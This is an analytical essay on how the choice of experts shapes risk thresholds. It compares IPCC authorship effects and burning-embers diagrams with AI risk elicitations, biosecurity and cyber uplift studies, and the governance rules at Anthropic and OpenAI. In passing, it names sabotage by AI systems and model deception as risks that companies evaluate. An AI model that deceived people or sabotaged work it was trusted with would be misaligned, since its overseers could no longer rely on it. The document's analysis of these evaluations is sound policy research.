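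### The fixed-effects comparison

To deal with these differences, Crippa and Bayer used a regression with fixed effects. In simplified form, it is

chance of acceptance = β × home-country share of authors + country effect + passage effect + error.

The country effect accounts for whatever makes one government's comments more successful on every passage, such as a larger staff or better English. The passage effect accounts for whatever makes a passage easier for every government to change, such as unclear writing. The coefficient β measures whether a government's comments are more successful than its average on passages where it has more authors than usual, after allowing for how other governments did on the same passages.

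Suppose, for illustration, that authors accept 45 per cent of Britain's comments on a passage where a tenth of the authors work in Britain, and 35 per cent on a passage where none do. Some of this 10-point difference might arise because the first passage was easier to change. If Jamaica has no authors on either passage, and 32 per cent of its comments are accepted on the first and 30 per cent on the second, the difference between the passages seems to account for two points. The other eight are associated with having British authors.

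In the actual data, when the share of academic authors from the commenting country was 10 percentage points higher, the chance of acceptance was about seven points higher. The predicted chance was 43 per cent when no academic author came from that country and 63 per cent when about a third did. Both figures exceed the observed average of 31 per cent because they are model predictions, so the difference between them is more informative than either one. The chance that a comment led to a deletion rose from 4 to 8 per cent, but this result was less certain and disappeared under another standard statistical model.

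A third is an unusually high share of authors. On a passage about energy demand, academics at British universities made up 12 per cent of the authors, which raised the predicted chance of acceptance for British comments by about nine percentage points. Most comments came from governments with few or no authors on the relevant passage. A rough calculation from Crippa and Bayer's averages suggests that the home-country advantage would account for about 60 of the more than 1,000 accepted comments. The effect on the whole summary is therefore probably modest, though it could be important in a passage that one country cares about and has helped to write.

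The result held when the researchers removed any one country or any one passage from the data, and when they counted only the summary's own authors. They found no home-country advantage for purely editorial comments, which suggests that authors respond to something about the substance of their own government's comments, and not simply to how well the government writes.

### Careers, knowledge or better comments

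Crippa and Bayer interpret the advantage as bias caused by career incentives. Governments appoint experts to national commissions and set priorities for research funding. An author who accepts a home government's comment may help direct attention, and eventually money, towards their own field. Authors would not need instructions from their governments to do this.

The researchers reject direct government pressure as an explanation because authors outside universities and research institutes, including ministry staff, showed no clear home-country advantage. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the estimate for these authors was about five points for every 10-point rise in their share, the same as for university and institute researchers combined, but less precise. Only about 5 per cent of all authors worked for ministries, so the data could hardly rule out pressure on them.

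A more serious difficulty is that governments may write their best comments on subjects in which their countries have the leading experts. If Britain is strong in research on energy demand, the IPCC is likely to choose British authors for that chapter, and British officials can easily consult other British specialists before commenting on it. The country effect adjusts only for the quality of Britain's comments in general, so it can't remove an advantage in one subject. The researchers also adjusted for each comment's length, readability and variety of vocabulary, but none of these measures whether the comment is scientifically correct.

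They also checked whether governments were more likely to comment on passages that their own countries' researchers had written, and found that they weren't. That makes it less likely that governments deliberately aim comments at friendly authors, but the comments they sent to those authors may still have been better than their others.

An author may also find a comment from their own country easier to understand. A Norwegian author might recognise the policy or dispute behind a brief Norwegian comment and see that the text needs correcting. Nationality would then still have affected the text, but through the author's knowledge, and the remedy would be to help authors understand other countries' comments too.

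### The survey and the experiment

In late 2025, Crippa and Bayer invited all 1,201 Fifth and Sixth Assessment authors to take an anonymous survey, and 225 did. Sixty per cent of respondents said becoming more visible as an expert was among their main reasons for joining the IPCC, and 26 per cent mentioned future academic or political appointments. Two-thirds believed IPCC reports influence national research strategies and funding. Nearly half had experienced a conflict between protecting a report's scientific integrity and promoting their own research, or had heard other authors describe one.

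These answers show that the incentives exist, but not that authors act on them when they read comments from their own country. The response rate was only 19 per cent, and authors with complaints about the process may have been more likely to reply. Some respondents denied that nationality matters. Others said that authors take particular care with comments from certain governments, because those governments push back harder when authors reject their suggestions.

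The same survey included an experiment that could have separated the effect of a government's identity from the effect of its comment's quality. Each author read six invented draft statements, each with an invented government comment, and decided whether to change the text. One comment proposed replacing "dominant driver" with "primary driver" in a sentence about human influence on warming. The survey attributed half of the comments to the author's own country and each of the rest to another country chosen at random. The wording of a comment stayed the same whichever country was named, so any consistent difference in acceptance would come from the name.

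The 167 authors with usable answers accepted about 54 per cent of comments from foreign governments and about 5 percentage points fewer from their own governments. This difference could easily be due to chance. The table compares the experiment with the analysis of real comments.

| Where the authors worked | Real comments: change in acceptance for each 10-point rise in the home-country share | Experiment: change when the comment came from the home government |
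|---|---|---|
| Universities | +7 points | −3 points (not significant) |
| Universities and research institutes | +5 points | −4 points (not significant) |
| Elsewhere, including ministries and companies | +5 points (not significant) | −18 to −19 points |

The large negative figure in the last row comes from only 19 people, so it deserves little weight. The whole sample was also small. Crippa and Bayer calculate that they would have needed about 400 respondents to reliably detect a 5-point effect, and they treat the result as no effect in either direction. But a preference as strong as the 20-point rise in the real data would probably have been visible among the academics, whose estimate was 3 points in the opposite direction with a standard error of about 5.

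The researchers offer two explanations for the conflicting results, and acknowledge that they thought of both after seeing the data. First, real authors can justify accepting a comment by pointing to the full report, which runs to more than 1,000 pages. The respondents had only a single sentence, so they may have worried about appearing loyal to their governments. Second, real authors decide in teams, so nobody can attribute a choice to one person, whereas each respondent decided alone. If these explanations are right, ministry staff rejected their own governments' comments most often because they had the most reason to fear accusations of favouritism.

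Both explanations are reasonable, and several respondents did say that they would have needed to see the underlying report. But the survey was anonymous, which should have reduced any fear of being accused. The experiment's result would also be expected if authors accept more real comments from home because those comments are better or easier to understand. Specialists could help settle this by judging the real comments without knowing which governments sent them. If home-country comments scored no higher but authors still accepted more of them, the case for bias would be much stronger.

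These findings complicate the argument about geographic breadth. Even if authors from different countries share the same training and scientific views, they may be more receptive to comments from their own governments, whether from self-interest or familiarity. A geographically broad team would then spread that advantage among more governments, though it might add little intellectual diversity.

### Burning embers

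The IPCC comes closest to setting risk thresholds in its "burning embers" diagrams. Each column represents one kind of risk, and its colour changes as global temperature rises. In the 2014 version, white means no detectable impact, yellow means moderate risk, red means high risk, and purple means very high risk. The original five columns, from 2001, cover threatened systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total worldwide damage, and large, abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

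Research can estimate how much coral will die at each temperature, but IPCC authors must decide how much dead coral counts as high risk. The gestational diabetes panels faced a similar decision when they had to choose a cut-off. Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, who include IPCC authors, note in their review *Burning Embers* that IPCC findings that risk increases beyond 1.5 or 2°C informed the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C.

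For *The Colour of Risk* (2012), Mahony and Hulme interviewed 11 scientists who had worked on the diagrams. Little research on impacts existed when the first team began, so its members had to use personal judgment to decide where the colours should change. They considered a traffic-light design but rejected green, because it would have suggested that some warming was safe. That choice reflected a view about acceptable risk as well as a reading of the evidence. The team reached its judgments by consensus, and Zommers and colleagues report that it did not document the process systematically.

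Other researchers soon treated these judgments as data. In 2004, Mastrandrea and Schneider used the five temperatures at which the columns began to turn red to calculate the probability of "dangerous" climate change under different policies. As Mahony and Hulme point out, this turned deliberately blurred colours back into exact numbers. If the first team's composition had affected where it placed the red, that effect would have carried over into those probabilities.

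The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, published in 2007, listed seven criteria for deciding which risks were most serious, including a harm's size, timing and reversibility. The authors did not apply the seventh, the importance of the system at risk, because they thought policymakers should make that value judgment. They still had to make others, such as how large or irreversible a harm must be to count as high risk.

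### Different authors, different temperatures

The 2007 team was also almost entirely new, as only two of its 19 members had worked on the corresponding chapter in 2001. The temperature at which risk passed from moderate to high, averaged over the five columns, fell from 2.85°C in the 2001 assessment to 1.5°C in the update. The research had changed as well as the panel, and Zommers and colleagues attribute most of the difference to new findings, such as better evidence on which regions were especially vulnerable, although they did not try to measure how much each cause contributed.

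The lines moved differently from one another, which gives their explanation some support. If the new authors had simply been more cautious than the old ones, every line should have moved down. Across successive reports, the lines for threatened systems and for the distribution of harm stayed fairly stable. The line for large, abrupt changes fell furthest, from about 5.5°C above pre-industrial levels in 2001 to below 2°C in 2018, as evidence accumulated that ice sheets were less stable than scientists had thought. The lines for extreme weather rose slightly in 2014, probably in part because the authors had begun to require evidence that climate change had caused the impacts.

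This is still much weaker evidence than the medical comparisons, in which different panels rated the same cases at about the same time. Each new IPCC team worked with new research, revised definitions and the previous team's diagram. Seeing that diagram might have led new members to leave some lines in place that they would have put elsewhere on their own.

Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues have since collected the diagrams from all the reports in a single database. Without high levels of adaptation, most risks reach the high level at around 2 to 2.3°C of warming. The closeness of so many judgments about different risks is reassuring, but the authors may also have shared a reference point. Mahony and Hulme trace the diagrams' design to a traffic-light scheme from around 1990 that already put its red light at 2°C. That temperature had been prominent in climate policy for decades and could have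 influenced authors from any country or discipline.

The 2007 report didn't include the updated diagram. Stephen Schneider, who helped lead the chapter, said that four countries dependent on fossil fuels had accepted the text but refused the figure, apparently because it was "too much of a judgment". *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity* (Mahony, 2015) also links the omission to objections from governments. Mahony and Hulme's interviews add other causes: the authors had prepared the diagram late, it was missing from the underlying chapter, and some of the working group's leaders disliked the approach. A group made up mostly of the chapter's authors published the diagram in a scientific journal in 2009. The choice of authors may have influenced where the diagram's lines were drawn, but governments had a large say in whether it appeared in an official report.

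### Eight experts and the land report

The IPCC's 2019 report on climate change and land used a more formal procedure, which Zommers and colleagues describe. Eight of its authors, chosen from different regions, disciplines and chapters, drew the lines between risk levels. They first built a shared database from more than 300 articles and agreed on what each level meant. For example, a risk could count as moderate if it was likely to affect fewer than a million people.

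Each expert then privately estimated the temperatures at which each risk would pass from one level to the next, and gave reasons. The organisers circulated the estimates without names, and the experts could revise them. In a final round, the group discussed every threshold with a facilitator until they reached consensus. They also had to compromise on how to express uncertainty, since a narrower temperature range is more useful to policymakers but experts can be less confident that it is right.

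For the stability of food supplies, the experts' estimates of where undetectable risk becomes moderate, and where high risk becomes very high, moved closer together between the first two rounds. Their estimates of where moderate risk becomes high barely changed. Seeing colleagues' evidence and reasons did not produce agreement on that threshold, so its final range depended on the group discussion.

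Zommers and colleagues believe that the experts' varied backgrounds reduced the influence of individual biases, but they recommend a more diverse group in future. Because only one group of eight gave estimates, nobody can tell how far a different eight would have moved the thresholds. Removing names from the estimates protected the experts from pressure to conform, but made it harder for outsiders to check whether disagreements were related to discipline or nationality.

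## How AI risk estimates vary with who is asked

Medical researchers gave different panels the same operations to rate and compared the results. Research on AI has no close equivalent, but surveys and expert elicitations (structured procedures for obtaining and combining numerical judgments) show how far estimates of AI risk differ between subject experts, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the public. Nearly all of these studies collect predictions rather than judgments about how much risk is acceptable, so they cover only part of what goes into a threshold.

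### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do by September 2030. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the anonymous answers of others. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

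For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Experts first assumed governments and companies would continue their existing practices, and then assumed governments and companies would also make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

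The mean estimated probability of a catastrophe under existing practices was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, existing practices (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
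| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

Environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) also stayed above 10 per cent with pragmatic efforts.

Because these figures are means, a minority with very high estimates could account for much of them. If a quarter of the experts said 60 per cent and the rest said 8 per cent, the mean would be 21 per cent, although three-quarters of the panel had given a figure below 10. The real distribution may be less extreme, but Saeri and colleagues report that experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophe. Fewer than 18 risks might well have been above the threshold if medians had been used.

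The line is also somewhat arbitrary. Saeri and colleagues describe 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it. In pilot testing, a financial loss counted as catastrophic above $10 billion. They raised the figure to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. Under the lower figure, respondents with the same beliefs would presumably have given higher probabilities of catastrophe.

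The paper also argues that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks. This judgment comes from the paper's reading of those frameworks. The survey didn't ask the experts what probability they would accept.

Among the experts who gave an employer, 69 per cent worked at universities or other research organisations, 5 per cent in government and 4 per cent (nine people) at frontier AI companies. About 79 per cent of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. The survey team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them took part. The other participants apparently came through targeted outreach or a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general.

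Each expert rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, and may have been especially worried about those. The study therefore amounts to 24 overlapping panels, ranging from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can interpret. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all 272 experts could name the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th in the severity ratings, which only specialists in each risk supplied. Specialists in overreliance may be less worried about it than other experts are, or the ranks may differ only because the two questions were different.

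The paper reports the experts' answers only in aggregate, so it doesn't show whether company employees gave lower probabilities than academics. The data are public, so other researchers could make the comparison, but nine employees of frontier companies, spread across 24 risks, are too few for a reliable answer.

The experts also gave the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Few of them worked for either group, so they were mostly assigning responsibility to others. Saeri and colleagues consider disagreement about responsibility largely normative, so a panel with more company employees might have divided it differently even if it had agreed with this one about every probability.

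### Subject experts and superforecasters

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalists would lack the knowledge to distinguish 24 technical risks. They acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

The best-known evidence for this gap is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast catastrophes and debated them, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters were also generally less worried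 than the relevant experts about biological risks.

The tournament's probabilities for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, far below those in the Delphi study. But the tournament defined a catastrophe as roughly 800 million deaths, whereas a $100 billion loss was enough in the Delphi study, so the gap is weak evidence of which group was more pessimistic.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. This gives no reason to prefer either group. It is also a weak test of their views on extinction, because someone who put the risk this century at 3 per cent and someone who put it at 0.38 per cent would both have expected humanity to survive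 until 2025.

Experts and superforecasters have been closer on more specific questions about AI and biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent if it enabled an additional 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack. Six subject experts and five superforecasters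 reviewed the work and arrived at similar medians, though all were very uncertain.

Superforecasters and biologists both expected AI to take longer to match the virologists than it did. Most participants in the larger study thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. A company that relied on either group to decide when it would need safeguards would have been about five years late. Adding superforecasters to a panel of biologists would therefore not have helped much here.

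### A laboratory trial with a known answer

Experts and superforecasters have also made the opposite mistake. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and several language models, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. The novices had eight weeks to complete three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists had predicted.

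| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The actual rates correspond to about five people with the internet alone and four with language models, and the difference was not significant.

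The virologists were furthest from the result, mainly because they greatly overestimated what novices could do without AI. People who have worked in a laboratory for years may forget how much they had to learn by practice. The virologists expected AI to make less difference than the superforecasters did. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it.

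Which group would have recommended stronger safeguards therefore depends on the dangerous-capability criterion. Suppose a developer had to add safeguards if at least 25 per cent of novices with the model completed the tasks. Going by the medians, virologists would have expected the model to meet that criterion, but superforecasters would not. The reverse would have been true if the criterion had been a doubling of the success rate.

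The differences between the groups are uncertain. The clearest was between the virologists' predictions for novices with AI and everyone else's, and it fell just short of conventional statistical significance (P = 0.065). However, when Parry and colleagues randomly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75 per cent of the resamples. This was also a single trial of models from mid-2025, and much more capable models have appeared since.

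The forecasters who predicted the trial's results most accurately thought a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only slightly less likely than the whole group did. Before the results, the median estimate of all 77 forecasters was 0.3 per cent. The 15 most accurate, who included ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts but no virologists, had a median of 0.18 per cent. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

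The range of estimates narrowed considerably once people had seen the results and one another's forecasts. All the groups treated the trial as relevant evidence and would have raised their estimates if a later trial had found a large benefit from AI. If 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7 per cent. Differences in knowledge therefore seem to explain part of the original disagreement, although some people may have just moved their estimates towards the group's.

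### From benchmark scores to cyber damage

Most tests of AI measure what a model can do, so someone has to judge what harm would follow. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to quantify that judgment. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each risk model combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage per success, much like the expected-harm formula for deliberate misuse.

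The researchers first estimate each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then choose a benchmark, such as Cybench (40 tasks from hacking competitions), and rank its tasks by difficulty. They tell experts the hardest task that an imagined AI model can solve, and the experts estimate each quantity again for attackers who have that model. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. After a discussion, the experts revise their estimates privately.

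A computer then fits a probability distribution to each answer, draws values at random from one expert's distributions at a time, and calculates the yearly damage. Repeating this many times gives a range of expected damage for each level of AI capability. In principle, a regulator that had already decided how much damage to accept could find the benchmark task at which the expected damage from a model would exceed that limit.

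Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom SaferAI approached made estimates for a scenario in which criminals use ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure that was only a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

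Some experts were also much less sensitive than others to being in a minority. If experts took their colleagues' disagreement as a sign that they might be wrong, those with unusual estimates should have given wider ranges. For each expert, Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between how unusual the estimates were and how wide the ranges were, and it varied from 0.08 to 0.8. A method that gives more weight to people who sound certain could therefore give a lot of weight to someone whose certainty means little.

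Because experts' time is expensive, SaferAI also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones. A regulator that used the simulated panel would probably let models become more capable before requiring safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of their exact numbers for decisions yet.

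### Two groups with the same evidence

An earlier SaferAI pilot comes closer to comparing panels. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts for the chance that a criminal group would successfully create and deploy malware against a large company. Without AI, the chance was 25 per cent. The organisers split the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation and including people from the public and private sectors in each group. Both groups had the same materials and followed the same steps.

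The experts considered five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had taken about four hours to solve the fourth. Two people had left by the time the experts reached that task, and the researchers later excluded two others who had misunderstood the question, which left three experts in one group and two in the other. These are their estimates for attackers with an AI model that could solve the fourth task.

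| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Group A thought many criminal groups have limited skills, so an AI model that could solve such a task would help them a great deal. Group B argued that competition puzzles are tidy and isolated, while real malware requires handling many connected problems at once. The estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 to 25 percentage points.

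The expert who began at 40 per cent ended at 55. In Group B, where the others had said 32 and 35, the same person might easily have moved down. Group A's final average was 33 percentage points above the attackers' original 25 per cent chance, and Group B's was eight points above it. If the rest of the attack stayed the same, Group A would estimate about four times as much additional damage from the AI model as Group B.

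Five people are too few to support any general conclusion, the organisers did not assign them to groups at random, and participants had only 15 minutes per task. Still, the groups reached very different answers even though the organisers had balanced them on the usual characteristics. A list of members' professions and employers would not have shown which of them trusted hacking competitions as a guide to real attacks.

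### The continuing panel of experts, forecasters and the public

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed a standing group of computer scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the professions' forecasts in the first three months. In the medical evidence, by contrast, specialty was the most consistent influence on ratings. But the doctors were judging whether to use a procedure that some of them performed for a living. Economists and computer scientists might also agree less if the institute asked them when a company must stop selling a model.

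People's existing beliefs about AI may predict their forecasts better than their professions do. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected AI to reach a roughly human level before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks in 2025. An organiser could therefore skew a panel's forecasts by choosing members who hold particular views, even with an equal mix of professions.

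The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the groups' answers from April and May 2026. The panel rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact by 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median year by which AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
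| Median forecast of the longest such task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions, while the public expected slower progress. All three groups probably underestimated progress in 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of three hours and six minutes.

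The groups' views also change quickly. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average for AI's impact rose by 0.39 points, more than twice the remaining 0.17-point gap between them and the experts. When a panel meets could therefore matter more than whether its members are superforecasters or experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median date for AI of broadly human ability also moved, from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. It leaves open whether this reflected real progress or a habit of always placing such AI about 15 to 25 years away.

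The public is more pessimistic about AI's effects, which suggests but doesn't show that it would accept less risk. Under the earlier rule, people who expect large benefits from AI should require a higher probability of danger before restricting a model. Experts and superforecasters might therefore choose more permissive thresholds than the public, even though they expect AI to change the world more. But people can expect benefits and still want very strict limits on catastrophic risks. The panel's survey covered AI's likely effects, not the chance of catastrophe people would tolerate. Schuett and colleagues did ask how thresholds should be set, but they surveyed only experts.

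### What different estimates would do to a threshold

Disagreement within these groups is often larger than disagreement between them. Before the 77 forecasters learned the results of the laboratory trial, the middle half of their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. If an organiser picked nine people at random from a large population with the same spread of opinion, the panel's median would be 1 per cent or higher about one time in 20, and 0.005 per cent or lower about as often. If a government's risk threshold lay between those figures, a randomly chosen panel could put the risk above or below it.

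Testing can remove some of this disagreement. Once the trial had measured how many novices succeeded, a developer no longer needed to choose between the virologists' 40 per cent and the superforecasters' 16 per cent. The developer would still need someone to judge how many of those novices might attack anyone, and what chance of an attack is too high. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the European Union's code of practice requires developers to use "state of the art" methods to model risk but doesn't define what those methods are. Developers therefore have considerable freedom to choose whom to ask and how to combine their answers.

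None of these studies can show how much that choice would move a threshold. No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to panels and had each panel set a threshold for the same AI model. Gaps between survey groups are a poor guide to how panels would differ, because discussion can narrow a gap, as in the English experiment with doctors, or widen it, as in SaferAI's pilot. A useful experiment would need several panels of each kind, and each panel would have to state separately how much harm it expects and how much it would accept.

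## Who sets the thresholds inside AI companies

Most thresholds for advanced AI come from the companies that build it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Outsiders can usually work out from these frameworks which office proposes a threshold, which one decides whether a model has crossed it, and which one can overrule that decision, but they can learn much less about the people who hold those offices.

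### Anthropic's experts, executives and trustees

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers at least four dangers: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research.

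Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees criticise the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with developing or releasing the models. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to elect some of the company's directors.

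The board and the trust must approve the report themselves when the decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk from Anthropic's models relative to the risk from other companies' models. The choice of baseline can change the estimate a great deal. In the earlier example of 20 groups a year attempting a $1 billion attack, suppose that a rival's model has already raised each group's chance of success from 1 to 1.9 per cent, and Anthropic's would raise it to 2 per cent. Anthropic's model adds $200 million of expected damage a year compared with a world without AI, but only $20 million compared with a world that has the rival's model. If every company used its rivals' models as the baseline, each could call its own contribution small while the total kept growing.

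Whether a company may excuse a risk because its rivals already impose a similar one is a question of values, so there is good reason to involve more people than two executives. But somebody must first decide that marginal risk played a major role. The policy does not assign that decision to anyone, though it gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the general job of interpreting the policy, so the officer presumably makes it.

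Outside review is compulsory only if a report meets two conditions. It must cover a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version must omit information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can declare that the omissions are that serious. A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself make a review compulsory. However, since April 2026 the trust has been able to request a review of any report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

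A reviewing organisation, the people who conduct the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals also must not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company. Anthropic must also choose reviewers who have reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

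These minimum rules don't cover past employment, friendship or what a reviewer has argued about AI. Reviewers must also have significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, and many people with that experience probably know one another and learned from the same research. The rules should reduce bias from money, but they can do little about mistakes that the whole field shares.

Reviewers receive a nearly complete report within a week of when the board and the trust get it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer will normally have made their decision. Reviewers can disagree publicly with the company's conclusions, but they can't block a release. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

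The power to rewrite a threshold may matter as much as the power to apply it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and three of them changed the threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. In the July version, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed constant because progress from other sources had slowed. Its reason was that progress might well continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. That is reasonable, but another group might have worried more that AI was by then doing much of the research.

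Applying the threshold also takes judgment. In February, under the previous policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The company acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When assessments are this subjective, the result may depend on which employees make them.

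### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability threshold. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development too.

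At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company reviews the test results, recommends whether to treat a model as having crossed a threshold, and assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes all the final decisions and can do so without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

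OpenAI's chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The chair makes the final decision if the group needs one. On a medical panel, replacing one member whose views are near the middle can change the result. In OpenAI's group, a new ordinary member can change the advice only by persuading the chair, while a new chair can change it directly. Either change affects the outcome only if leadership follows the advice. In the framework, OpenAI promises a "diversity of perspectives" in the group but doesn't give the members' names, number or professions.

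The group may ask for an independent expert's opinion but does not have to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, similarly states that OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts on risks and safeguards. This wording lets OpenAI choose whether to ask anyone, whom to ask, and how much weight to give the answer.

OpenAI consults outsiders. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of abilities such as deception, laboratory planning and hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes these tests as a supplement to the company's own evaluations. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg that the company would also set up a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners.

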